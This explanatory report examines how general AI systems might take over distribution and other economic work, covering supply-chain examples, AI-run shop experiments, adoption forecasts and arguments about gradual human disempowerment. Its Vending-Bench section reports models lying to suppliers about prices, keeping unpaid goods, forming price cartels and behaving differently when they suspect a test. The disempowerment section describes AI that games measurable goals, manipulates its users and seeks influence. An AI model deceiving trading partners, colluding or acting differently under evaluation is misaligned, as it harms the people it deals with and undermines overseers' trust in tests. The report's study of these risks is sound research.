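The case for delegation is therefore strongest where a mistake is mild and easy to reverse and the patient would otherwise go without care. Renewing a stable blood-pressure prescription can qualify, but allocating intensive-care beds does not. Utah could test this by randomly assigning some low-risk renewals to the AI alone and others to doctors, then comparing how many patients in each group kept taking their medicine and how many were hospitalized.

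## What would it take for AI to run the distribution of goods?

When an AI renews a prescription, the patient still needs a pharmacy that has the medicine. Distribution is the work of getting it there. Much of that work is making small decisions about quantities and timing, and software already makes many of them. The rest is mostly lifting, carrying and driving.

### A box of insulin, from order to shelf

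Supplying insulin involves most of these decisions, because it must stay cold and it expires. The pharmacy first forecasts how many boxes its customers will need, usually with stock software that works from past sales. The software places an order when stock falls below a set level, and the pharmacist can change the order.

At the wholesaler, a warehouse program chooses where to store the boxes and which to send first, normally those closest to expiry. Another program groups the orders into van loads and plans the route. Workers load the boxes for the last stop first so that the driver can reach those for earlier stops. Manufacturers, insurers and governments negotiate the price of insulin, but software may set the price of a loaf of bread in a supermarket and lower it near closing time.

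These systems are narrow, and people handle the tasks that none of them cover. If a clinic opens next door, a pharmacist has to realise that last year's sales are a poor guide to demand. A general agent could read about the clinic, raise the forecast, find a second wholesaler and dispute a wrong invoice.

### Robots and hands in the warehouse

Amazon has more robots than any other company. It announced its millionth in mid-2025, in a network of more than 300 sites. Many are wheeled machines that carry shelving units to a worker, who would otherwise walk the aisles. A set of AI models called DeepFleet directs the robots' traffic, and Amazon claims it has shortened their travel time by 10%. But DeepFleet does not decide what to stock or whom to supply.

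Robot arms do some of the handling. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) describes one, Sparrow, that can recognise hundreds of millions of different products. Another, Vulcan, has force sensors that give it a sense of touch. Vulcan has worked at sites in Spokane and Hamburg since 2025, but Amazon does not plan to use it more widely until 2027.

A warehouse with no staff is easiest to build when everything in it arrives on pallets or in standard boxes. Amazon, which sells goods as varied as toothbrushes, tents and glassware, still had about 1.576 million employees at the end of 2025, according to Business News This Week's *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era*. That total covers all of Amazon's businesses, so comparing it with the number of robots is a poor way to judge how automated a warehouse is. Advanced robotic sites need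 30% more maintenance and engineering staff, according to JawaPos' *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* (2026).

Internal Amazon documents obtained by the New York Times estimated that automation could let the company avoid hiring 160,000 Americans by 2027 and 600,000 by 2033. These estimates refer to jobs Amazon would not need to fill, rather than layoffs. Amazon replied that the documents were out of context and reflected one team's ideas.

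General models are still poor at physical work. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine models each controlled a simulated humanoid robot. All nine got full marks for moving around a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but they kept failing to grasp objects. Whenever a robot managed to put a box on a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms, and the models placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Purpose-built arms like Sparrow do much better. Better control software could also help quickly. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, it raised one model's success at standing up three bottles from five attempts in ten to all ten.

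People in a warehouse can do the lifting without deciding how the work is done, just as nurses in a clinic can follow an AI's orders. Brian Greenwood, a business professor at George Mason University, points out that robots can set the pace of work. He co-wrote a study of Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2019. It found 40% fewer severe injuries at robotic sites but 77% more minor ones, possibly because people worked faster.

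### Project Vend

Running a small shop tests an AI's business decisions without requiring it to move goods. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers through the office messaging system. Andon's staff filled the shelves and secretly played the wholesaler. The model's instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

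The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and at one point it claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

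Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic credits the required checks with much of the improvement, which suggests that AI agents benefit from routine office procedures much as new employees do.

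A second AI, the "CEO", helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after its arrival, but it approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Neither agent saw a problem with a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them it was illegal. American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius also accepted one employee's unsupported claim about a staff vote and declared another employee the real CEO.

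Customers in a newspaper office were harder on a pair of AI agents, which started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, according to Futurism.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs also runs a simulation to compare models under the same conditions. In the original version, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), every model had runs that went off course. In these runs, models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or fell into long, irrelevant loops from which they rarely recovered.

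Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the benchmark, gives a model $500 to run a vending machine for one simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may cheat, deliver late or close, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

| Who runs the machine | Balance after one year | Share of the human estimate |
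|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| A strong human strategy (Andon's estimate) | about $63,000 | 100% |

The models' figures are averages from September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports the human estimate. The best model made about a quarter of what a skilled person might make. But a year of GPT-6 Sol's decisions cost only $104 in fees, so a company could save money by using it even if a person would run the machine better.

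Claudius was too generous, but several newer models cheated in the simulation. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 understated its old supplier's prices by about 21% when it quoted them to a new supplier, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had not paid for. In a version where models compete at the same location, Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. It paid $8.54 in refunds across those games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

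This is partly because the instructions tell each model that only its final balance counts. But a model could score well without cheating. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper about the simulation and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. The model bargained weakly, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and finished twelfth. A model that cheats simulated suppliers might treat real ones honestly, or the reverse, so the simulation is weak evidence of how a model would treat real suppliers.

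Results with real money are more modest. In April 2026 an AI called Luna opened a shop in San Francisco with a $100,000 budget and human staff. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that the shop was not yet profitable. Luna wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and took months to act on an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissal only after staff at Andon Labs prompted it to look for the policy. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where models invent and run their own businesses, the firms on display had made zero to four sales each, and all were losing money.

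### How sensible orders cause a glut

A supply chain can go wrong even if every firm in it follows a reasonable rule. Suppose a pharmacy sells 100 boxes of insulin a week and keeps three times its latest weekly demand in stock, or 300 boxes. Its wholesaler and the manufacturer follow the same rule, and every delivery arrives before the next week starts. Then the pharmacy's sales rise to 110.

After selling 110 boxes, the pharmacy has 190 left. It now wants 330, so it orders 140. The wholesaler ships those and has 160 left, but three weeks of its latest demand is now 420, so it orders 260. In general, each firm orders:

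latest demand + 3 × (latest demand − previous demand)

By this rule, the manufacturer makes 740 boxes. Customers bought 10% more insulin, and the factory's output rose by 640%.

The next week the pharmacy sells 110 boxes again and orders 110. The wholesaler sees the pharmacy's order fall from 140 to 110, so it orders only 20 from the manufacturer. The manufacturer has 760 boxes left after shipping those, so it makes none. If it laid off workers or cancelled ingredient orders, it might be unprepared for the next real increase in demand.

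| | Week 1, each firm sees only its own orders | Week 2 | Week 1, all firms see the pharmacy's sales | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Pharmacy orders | 140 | 110 | 140 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 260 | 20 | 170 | 110 |
| Manufacturer makes | 740 | 0 | 200 | 110 |

In the right half of the table, all three firms base their stock on the pharmacy's sales. The swing is much smaller but does not disappear, because each firm still adds 30 boxes to its own stock.

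Economists call this growth in the swings the bullwhip effect. Business schools teach it with the beer game, in which four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery, and deliveries take time. In a 1989 study by John Sterman of MIT, human teams' costs averaged about ten times those of a good ordering rule. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue later let players see the stock of every firm in the chain. This reduced the swings without eliminating them, because players still gave too little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received.

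A team that included David Simchi-Levi, also of MIT, later gave all four positions to language models. In 2025 it reported that some models ran the chain at a lower cost than student teams, although the results depended on the model and its instructions. The game has one product and simple rules, so doing well in it is weaker evidence than running a profitable shop would be.

One agent in charge of the whole chain could do more than share information. Its data would show that the rise was only ten boxes, so it could have the factory make 110 and leave the stock alone. But firms have reasons to keep their data from one another. A wholesaler that knew a pharmacy was about to run out could charge it more. With a single controller, one bad forecast would also reach every firm at once, and one cyberattack could do the same. Attacks on individual food distributors have already stopped deliveries.

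### Who goes without in a shortage

Better forecasts make shortages rarer, but a factory fire or a flood can still leave too little for everyone. Someone then has to decide who goes without. Suppose a wholesaler has 60 boxes of insulin and three buyers who each want 40. A city chain offers $150 a box, an online pharmacy $120 and a rural hospital $100. The online pharmacy ordered first, the hospital second and the chain last.

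Some of the insulin is for people with type 1 diabetes, who can die within days without it. The chain needs 10 boxes for them, the online pharmacy 15 and the hospital 35. Many of the other patients could manage for a while on other drugs. The last column assumes that each buyer serves its type 1 patients first.

| Rule | City chain | Online pharmacy | Rural hospital | Boxes missing for type 1 patients |
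|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price | 40 | 20 | 0 | 35 |
| First to order | 0 | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Greatest need | 10 | 15 | 35 | 0 |

A wholesaler that allocates by price doesn't need to know anything about the patients, and a high price encourages other firms to send more and discourages hoarding. But a rich customer facing a mild inconvenience can outbid a poor customer whose life is at risk. A queue treats rich and poor alike if they can order equally quickly. If some buyers used agents that ordered within a second of the first news of a fire, a pharmacist who checked stock each morning would always be behind them.

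Allocating by need gives the best result in the table, but it depends on honest information. Each buyer could get more insulin by claiming more type 1 patients, and agents that invented price quotes to get a discount might do that too. Even a rule that fills the same fraction of every order rewards exaggeration. If all three buyers order 40, each gets 20. If two of them order 80 and the third honestly orders 40, the first two get 24 each and the third gets 12. So every buyer has a reason to inflate its order, and the manufacturer sees demand that does not exist.

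A general system could check people's claims of need against their prescriptions and past purchases, if the law let it read the records. That would make rationing by need more practical, but whoever ran the system would also hold the medical details of everyone who made a claim.

Today, manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacists make many of the decisions about who gets scarce goods, and governments sometimes overrule them with price caps or rationing. If a general AI system ran distribution, its owner could set the rule for a whole country by choosing the system's goal, perhaps years before a shortage and without considering one. A system told to maximise profit would sell to a large city pharmacy chain first. One told to fill as many orders as possible might serve small pharmacies near the warehouse and leave a rural hospital until last. A government could instead publish a rule for essential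 goods in advance, require the system to follow it, and let a hospital appeal to a person who could release stock. The government would also need its own record of who received what, because a company that favoured its best customers would have little reason to report it.

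## How fast could this work pass to general systems?

A government that wants to set rules for shortages before an AI runs the country's distribution needs to know roughly how long it has. Estimates range from a few years to many decades. People disagree mostly about how long an invention takes to become part of everyday work.

### Why institutions might set the pace

The best-known argument that this work will pass slowly to general systems is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change society as profoundly as electricity or the internet did, and about as gradually. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws slowly adapt. A much better model could therefore appear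 tomorrow without changing how a hospital treats its patients next year.

Narayanan and Kapoor think progress is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, largely because newer models are harder to test. One example they give is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic, which makes hospital record software. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

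Learning from experience is also slow when the experience is dangerous. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could put only a few more cars on the road after each improvement.

Even safe technologies can take a generation to raise productivity. Electricity had barely any effect on productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. A hospital that adds an AI agent to its existing forms and sign-offs might also gain little until it reorganises the work.

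None of this assumes that AI will stop improving. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their argument. They point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. But they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

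### Why AI might shorten every step

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, makes the opposing case. The forecasting group, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster, to begin two to ten years after 2025. AI companies could start without waiting for hospitals or regulators, because they face little regulation and already use their own models.

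A much more capable AI could then speed up the later steps. It could write the software that connects an agent to a warehouse, help engineers design robots, and prepare the evidence a regulator asks for. The AI Futures Project expects it to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. The group accepts that AI faces more obstacles with robots and factories than with office work, but does not think these will delay it for long.

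It also rejects the idea that driving must take decades to learn. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager would not need millions of miles of practice. This is a good argument about learning, but passengers and regulators also need proof of safety. A teenager's first twenty hours are weak evidence of how often that teenager will crash over a lifetime. An AI that learned to drive in a day would still have to build a record like Waymo's or pass simulations that people trusted.

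The two groups also disagree about who sets the pace of adoption. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users do, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital's involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys evidently asked about different things, and neither measured delegation, since a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan for flaws still decides on the treatment.

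In November 2025 both groups signed a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that industries would hand over tasks fairly gradually until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that current AI should not control critical systems on its own. They disagree about whether a company could build strong AGI mainly in its own laboratory or would need years of feedback from the outside world.

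The three *AI 2027* forecasters who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

AI companies' statements support both sides. According to the joint essay, major companies claimed that they would automate AI research and reach superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. But according to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that the spread of AI through the economy felt "sort of surprisingly slow" given what was possible. Altman sells AI, so he has little reason to understate its progress.

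### What firms have done so far

AI has spread slowly among American firms as a whole. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Firms' answers implied that 22% would do so within six months. From December to early May the rate stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Earlier figures are lower partly because the Bureau used to ask only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

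Most firms are small, so this percentage understates how many people work somewhere that uses AI. When the researchers weighted firms by number of employees, the share rose from 18% to 32%. But a firm counts as a user even if it only uses AI to draft advertisements, and 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41% of people surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that those first users were curious early adopters and that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. They add that almost a year after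 OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day.

Large companies are also adopting agents quickly. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June and reported the results in *The state of AI in 2026*. Among those at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

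However, only 37% of respondents credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Change was also slower than respondents expected. The share who predicted in 2025 that AI would shrink their workforce was about double the share who reported a year later that it had. The survey relies on what managers say about their own companies, and McKinsey sells advice on using AI, so the trends are more useful than the exact levels.

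Programming is the clearest case of fast adoption. In one survey cited by the AI Futures Project, 62% of programmers already used AI to help them code. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents. Programmers can test AI-written code in a safe copy of a system and restore the old version if it fails, which a hospital can't do with a patient. They need no licence to do this, and the companies that build AI employ many programmers who know what would help.

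The evidence so far fits the slow case better for the economy as a whole. But a rise from 27% to 40% in one year is much faster than electrification, and it occurred among the companies most likely to run large parts of these four sectors. A few banks or retailers could give agents control of much of a sector while the national average hardly changed.

### Ten million robotaxis

Plans for robotaxis show how much a forecast depends on what it assumes about growth. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, describes a reported plan to go from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. If the fleet kept multiplying by five every 14 months, its size after *n* months would be:

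4,000 × 5^(n/14)

| Date | Cars | Share of about 280 million American vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 4,000 | 0.001% |
| December 2027 | 20,000 | 0.007% |
| February 2029 | 100,000 | 0.04% |
| April 2030 | 500,000 | 0.2% |
| June 2031 | 2.5 million | 0.9% |
| August 2032 | 12.5 million | 4.5% |

The fleet would pass 10 million after five years and eight months. That is only 3.6% of American vehicles, but at Waymo's current 18 rides per car per day it would provide 180 million rides a day, about one for every two Americans. People could depend heavily on robotaxis while nearly all the country's vehicles still had human drivers.

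The date when Waymo's fleet would reach 10 million cars depends heavily on how we assume it grows. If Waymo meets its target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, the plan for 2027 is to multiply the fleet by 2.5. If it kept growing at that rate every year, it would reach 10 million in 2034. If Waymo kept adding 16,000 cars every 14 months, it would take more than 700 years.

A constant percentage growth rate becomes harder to sustain as the fleet grows. Stumpf reports that Hyundai plans to build "tens of thousands" of robotaxis for Waymo, which would be enough for the next step. But going from 2 million cars to 10 million would take 8 million new robotaxis in 14 months, and Americans buy only about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year. Waymo would also need depots, chargers, remote staff and passengers for all of them.

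Assuming that growth will soon stop would be just as risky. The National Academies note that self-driving has advanced more slowly than people imagined in the mid-2010s, but Waymo kept growing after Cruise lost its licence and then shut down, and China's freeze on new permits lasted only a few months. If growth did slow, cheaper sensors or a second successful company could restart it.

The calculation covers narrow systems that can grow only by adding cars. A general agent that dispatches cars or orders stock needs no factory, so a company could put one in charge of its whole fleet with a software update. Whether the company would take that risk would depend on what a mistake might cost and who would have to pay.

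### What slows each sector

| Sector | Physical equipment | Licences | Liability | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | None for planning; robots and vehicles for moving goods | Few for ordinary goods; more for medicines | Mostly contracts between firms | Usually waste or an empty shelf; sometimes a patient without insulin |
| Financial markets | Almost none beyond computers | Firms need them, with controls on their trading | The firm bears most losses and fines | Large losses within minutes, which can spread to other firms |
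| Transport | Vehicles, sensors, signals and depots | Permits for robotaxis; certification for aircraft | Fleet owners, suppliers or public bodies | Deaths, or a blocked city |
| Healthcare | None for advice; robots or human hands for care | Mostly written for human clinicians | Often unclear between doctor and company | Deaths, which staff may not trace to the AI |

These barriers suggest that ordering and stock planning will pass to general systems first, at least for ordinary goods. People already do the work on computers, few laws require a person to do it, and a manager can correct a bad order the next week. In McKinsey's survey, supply chain management was among the functions where respondents most often said AI had cut costs. The main evidence against this prediction is that wholesalers use AI less than the average American firm, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau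 Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). Large retailers with good data will probably make the change first, and small wholesalers much later.

Financial work should follow closely, and could come first. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 50% to 60% of very large finance firms used AI, among the highest rates in the economy. Agents need no new equipment to check payments or adjust a portfolio. But Knight Capital's losses give banks good reason to limit what an agent may do before a person checks it.

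Dispatching vehicles and timing traffic signals would probably come next, along with low-risk medical decisions such as renewing a stable prescription. Mistakes here can hurt people, but an organisation can start with one district or one drug and keep a person ready to step in. Automated driving will take longer to spread because it needs vehicles, and narrow systems may keep most of that work. Lorry drivers also inspect their vehicles, secure loads, keep food cold, make repairs and deal with paperwork. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy's view that these tasks are much harder to automate than motorway driving.

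Air traffic control, intensive care and hands-on nursing will probably be among the last jobs to pass to general systems, because a mistake can kill someone before anyone corrects it. Much of the nursing also needs capable robots. Even on ships, which have more room for error, people still supervise automated systems from on board or from a remote centre, according to the National Academies.

Cheap robots with reliable hands would change this order by bringing warehouse work and some nursing forward. A national law that licensed AI to prescribe and settled who pays for its mistakes would also change it, since routine medicine could then be automated before dispatching. A serious accident could delay automation in a sector. If agents emptied a large bank's accounts in an afternoon, regulators might forbid them to move money for years. Recursive self-improvement would probably bring all the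 dates closer together, but jobs where mistakes do little harm would still tend to go first unless governments stopped asking for proof of safety. They might stop in an emergency, or where there was nobody else to do the work. A rural hospital with no doctor on the night shift could let an AI make decisions that a city hospital would leave to its staff for another twenty years.

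## Could people lose control gradually, without any AI seizing it?

Some researchers fear that many sensible decisions to rely on AI could add up to a loss of control that nobody chose, even if no AI seizes it. For example, a rural hospital with no doctor at night is probably doing the best it can for its patients by letting an AI make decisions then. A haulier that lets software plan its routes saves fuel.

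*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, with no realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI or delegating decisions to it does not by itself have this effect. Shareholders, for example, let managers run a company but can still replace them.

### Why being needed gives people power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that people could lose control gradually, without any AI seizing it. It starts from the premise that economies and governments mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People in rich countries can easily buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all want to earn money. Customers can afford it mainly because someone pays them for their own work. Consumer spending makes up about 70%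 of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers.

People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because others need them. A government that lets its people become sick and uneducated loses taxes, workers and soldiers, and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

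The next premise is that AI could remove the need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. An AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would leave them less other work to move to. If firms used AI instead of staff, less money would reach households, so firms would have less reason to make what households want. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI in its police and army could ignore its citizens and stay in power. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which depends less on its people because it lives on income such as oil revenue.

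AI could also strengthen existing bad incentives. The companies that review Medicare claims already earn money when they refuse treatment, and a better AI could find more grounds for refusal.

One part of society may fail to correct another, because power in one part can be used to gain influence in the rest. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Fixing one problem can also create another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, households would have money to spend again, but they would rely for it on a government that no longer needed them.

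If the economy, the state and culture all drifted away from people's interests together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events. Firms and governments that tried to resist would face competition from those that did not. The process could also speed up because few people will train for a job they think AI will soon do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) summarises the path as general AI, then displaced workers, then lost autonomy. It notes that people may welcome the first stage for its benefits, which leaves most of the risk to manage later.

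### Powerless but rich, or powerless and poor

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and make fewer of its decisions. If American households doubled their spending while the economy grew twentyfold, they would live much better, but their share of the economy would fall from 70% to 7%. Most firms would then produce for other firms and their AI systems.

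A gradual loss of control could be hard to notice, because economic growth would be high, public services might improve and crime might fall. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools help Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Firms might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people need. For example, a chemical company might close its insulin plant because the site would earn more by supplying chip factories.

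Relative disempowerment need not lead to absolute disempowerment. In the example above, households can buy twice as much as before, even with only 7% of the economy. They would go hungry only if food and energy became much more expensive, or if somebody took their property and they were too weak to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how both could happen but do not show that either is likely.

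### Two earlier versions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar drift in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes it easier to achieve measurable goals, which differ from what people actually want. A police force could use AI to reduce reported crime, for instance, and the AI might discourage people from reporting crimes because that works better than preventing them. Investors might try to use their companies' growing profits to change the world, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded.

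For a while, people would notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complex for them to correct without AI, which would itself be pursuing something measurable. Christiano thought there might be no single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. His essay also describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which is closer to an AI seizing control.

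Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, focused on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies buy software that does most of a manager's job, and those that don't buy it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other because they close deals faster. They form a "production web" that needs no human workers and sells people very cheap goods. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water.

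Critch describes three versions of a gradual loss of control. In one, software replaces managers first. In another, it replaces engineers first. In the third, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow faster, so strict countries relax their rules or lose importance. All three end the same way because the competitive pressure is the same. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Shutting down one company or fixing one AI would therefore change little.

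Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to human extinction. That is his personal judgment, and other researchers would put the chance far lower.

### Rival freight firms

An example shows how competition could have this effect. Suppose several freight firms each charge $1,000 a load, spend $950 and keep $50. One of them gives dispatch to an AI, which saves $20 a load by finding return loads for lorries that would have come home empty. The firm cuts its price and wins customers. Its rivals adopt similar systems to win them back, and the price settles at $980. Every firm earns $50 a load again, and the customers keep the saving.

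The firms hand over pricing next. An AI can quote for a job in seconds, while a person might take an hour, and by then the customer may have booked someone else. Finally they hand over contracts, because their customers now use AI agents that try to renegotiate terms every day. Each change saves another $20 a load, and competition again forces the firms to pass the saving on to customers.

| Work given to AI | Cost per load | Market price | Profit with AI | Profit for one firm that returns all this work to people |
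|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $950 | $1,000 | $50 | $50 |
| Dispatch | $930 | $980 | $50 | $30 |
| Dispatch and pricing | $910 | $960 | $50 | $10 |
| Dispatch, pricing and contracts | $890 | $940 | $50 | −$10 |

**No single firm can turn back after the firms hand over contracts.** A firm that returned to people at that stage would lose $10 on every load. Turning back becomes unprofitable once the combined savings exceed the original profit. If each change had saved only $5, a firm could bring back all its staff and still earn $35 a load. However, the table assumes that the firm could easily find people who still knew how to do the work.

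The firms could still agree to return to using people. The price would then go back to $1,000, each firm would earn $50, and customers would pay about 6% more. But rivals that arranged this privately might break competition law, and foreign carriers could undercut them. A government would probably have to require the change, perhaps jointly with neighbouring countries.

The delivery industry could stop serving some people even if every AI system in it followed its firm's instructions. Suppose a rural hospital has one clerk who checks deliveries by hand, so each lorry waits an hour to unload. One delivery firm's AI raises the hospital's price, and another's declines to renew its contract. The hospital could then lose its deliveries even though nobody decided that it should.

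Later, even a government might find it hard to reverse the change. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that infrastructure and markets could become impossible to disentangle from AI. In freight, that could happen once warehouses, insurers and customers had designed their systems around the firms' agents. A warehouse that rearranged its unloading slots every minute could not easily go back to taking bookings by telephone. The government would have to change all these systems while keeping food and medicine moving.

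Calling the removal of AI "impossible" may be too strong, since societies have removed things deeply embedded in their economies. Countries took about half a century to remove lead from petrol. But oil companies had other ways to make petrol, and drivers could keep driving throughout. Removing AI from freight would be more like removing lead from petrol if firms kept trained people and simpler software available.

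### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios leave out the social mechanisms that would slow or redirect them. He says Kulveit and colleagues include only reinforcing feedback, in which one loss of influence leads to another. Societies also produce balancing feedback. If freight firms dismissed their dispatchers, for instance, the dispatchers might strike, voters might support them, and a government might limit what AI could do.

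Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička says that people act on what they believe is happening, just as a false rumour can cause a real bank run. So the public might demand restrictions on AI if it blamed AI for redundancies that bad management had caused.

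He also doubts that the change would be as uniform as Kulveit and colleagues suggest when they call the final loss "global and permanent". The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, while China's government has tighter control over companies. People within a country may also divide, with some defending AI because they work for AI companies or are attached to AI companions, and others resenting being told what to do by a machine. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before anyone has built such AI. He calls this upheaval a "social singularity".

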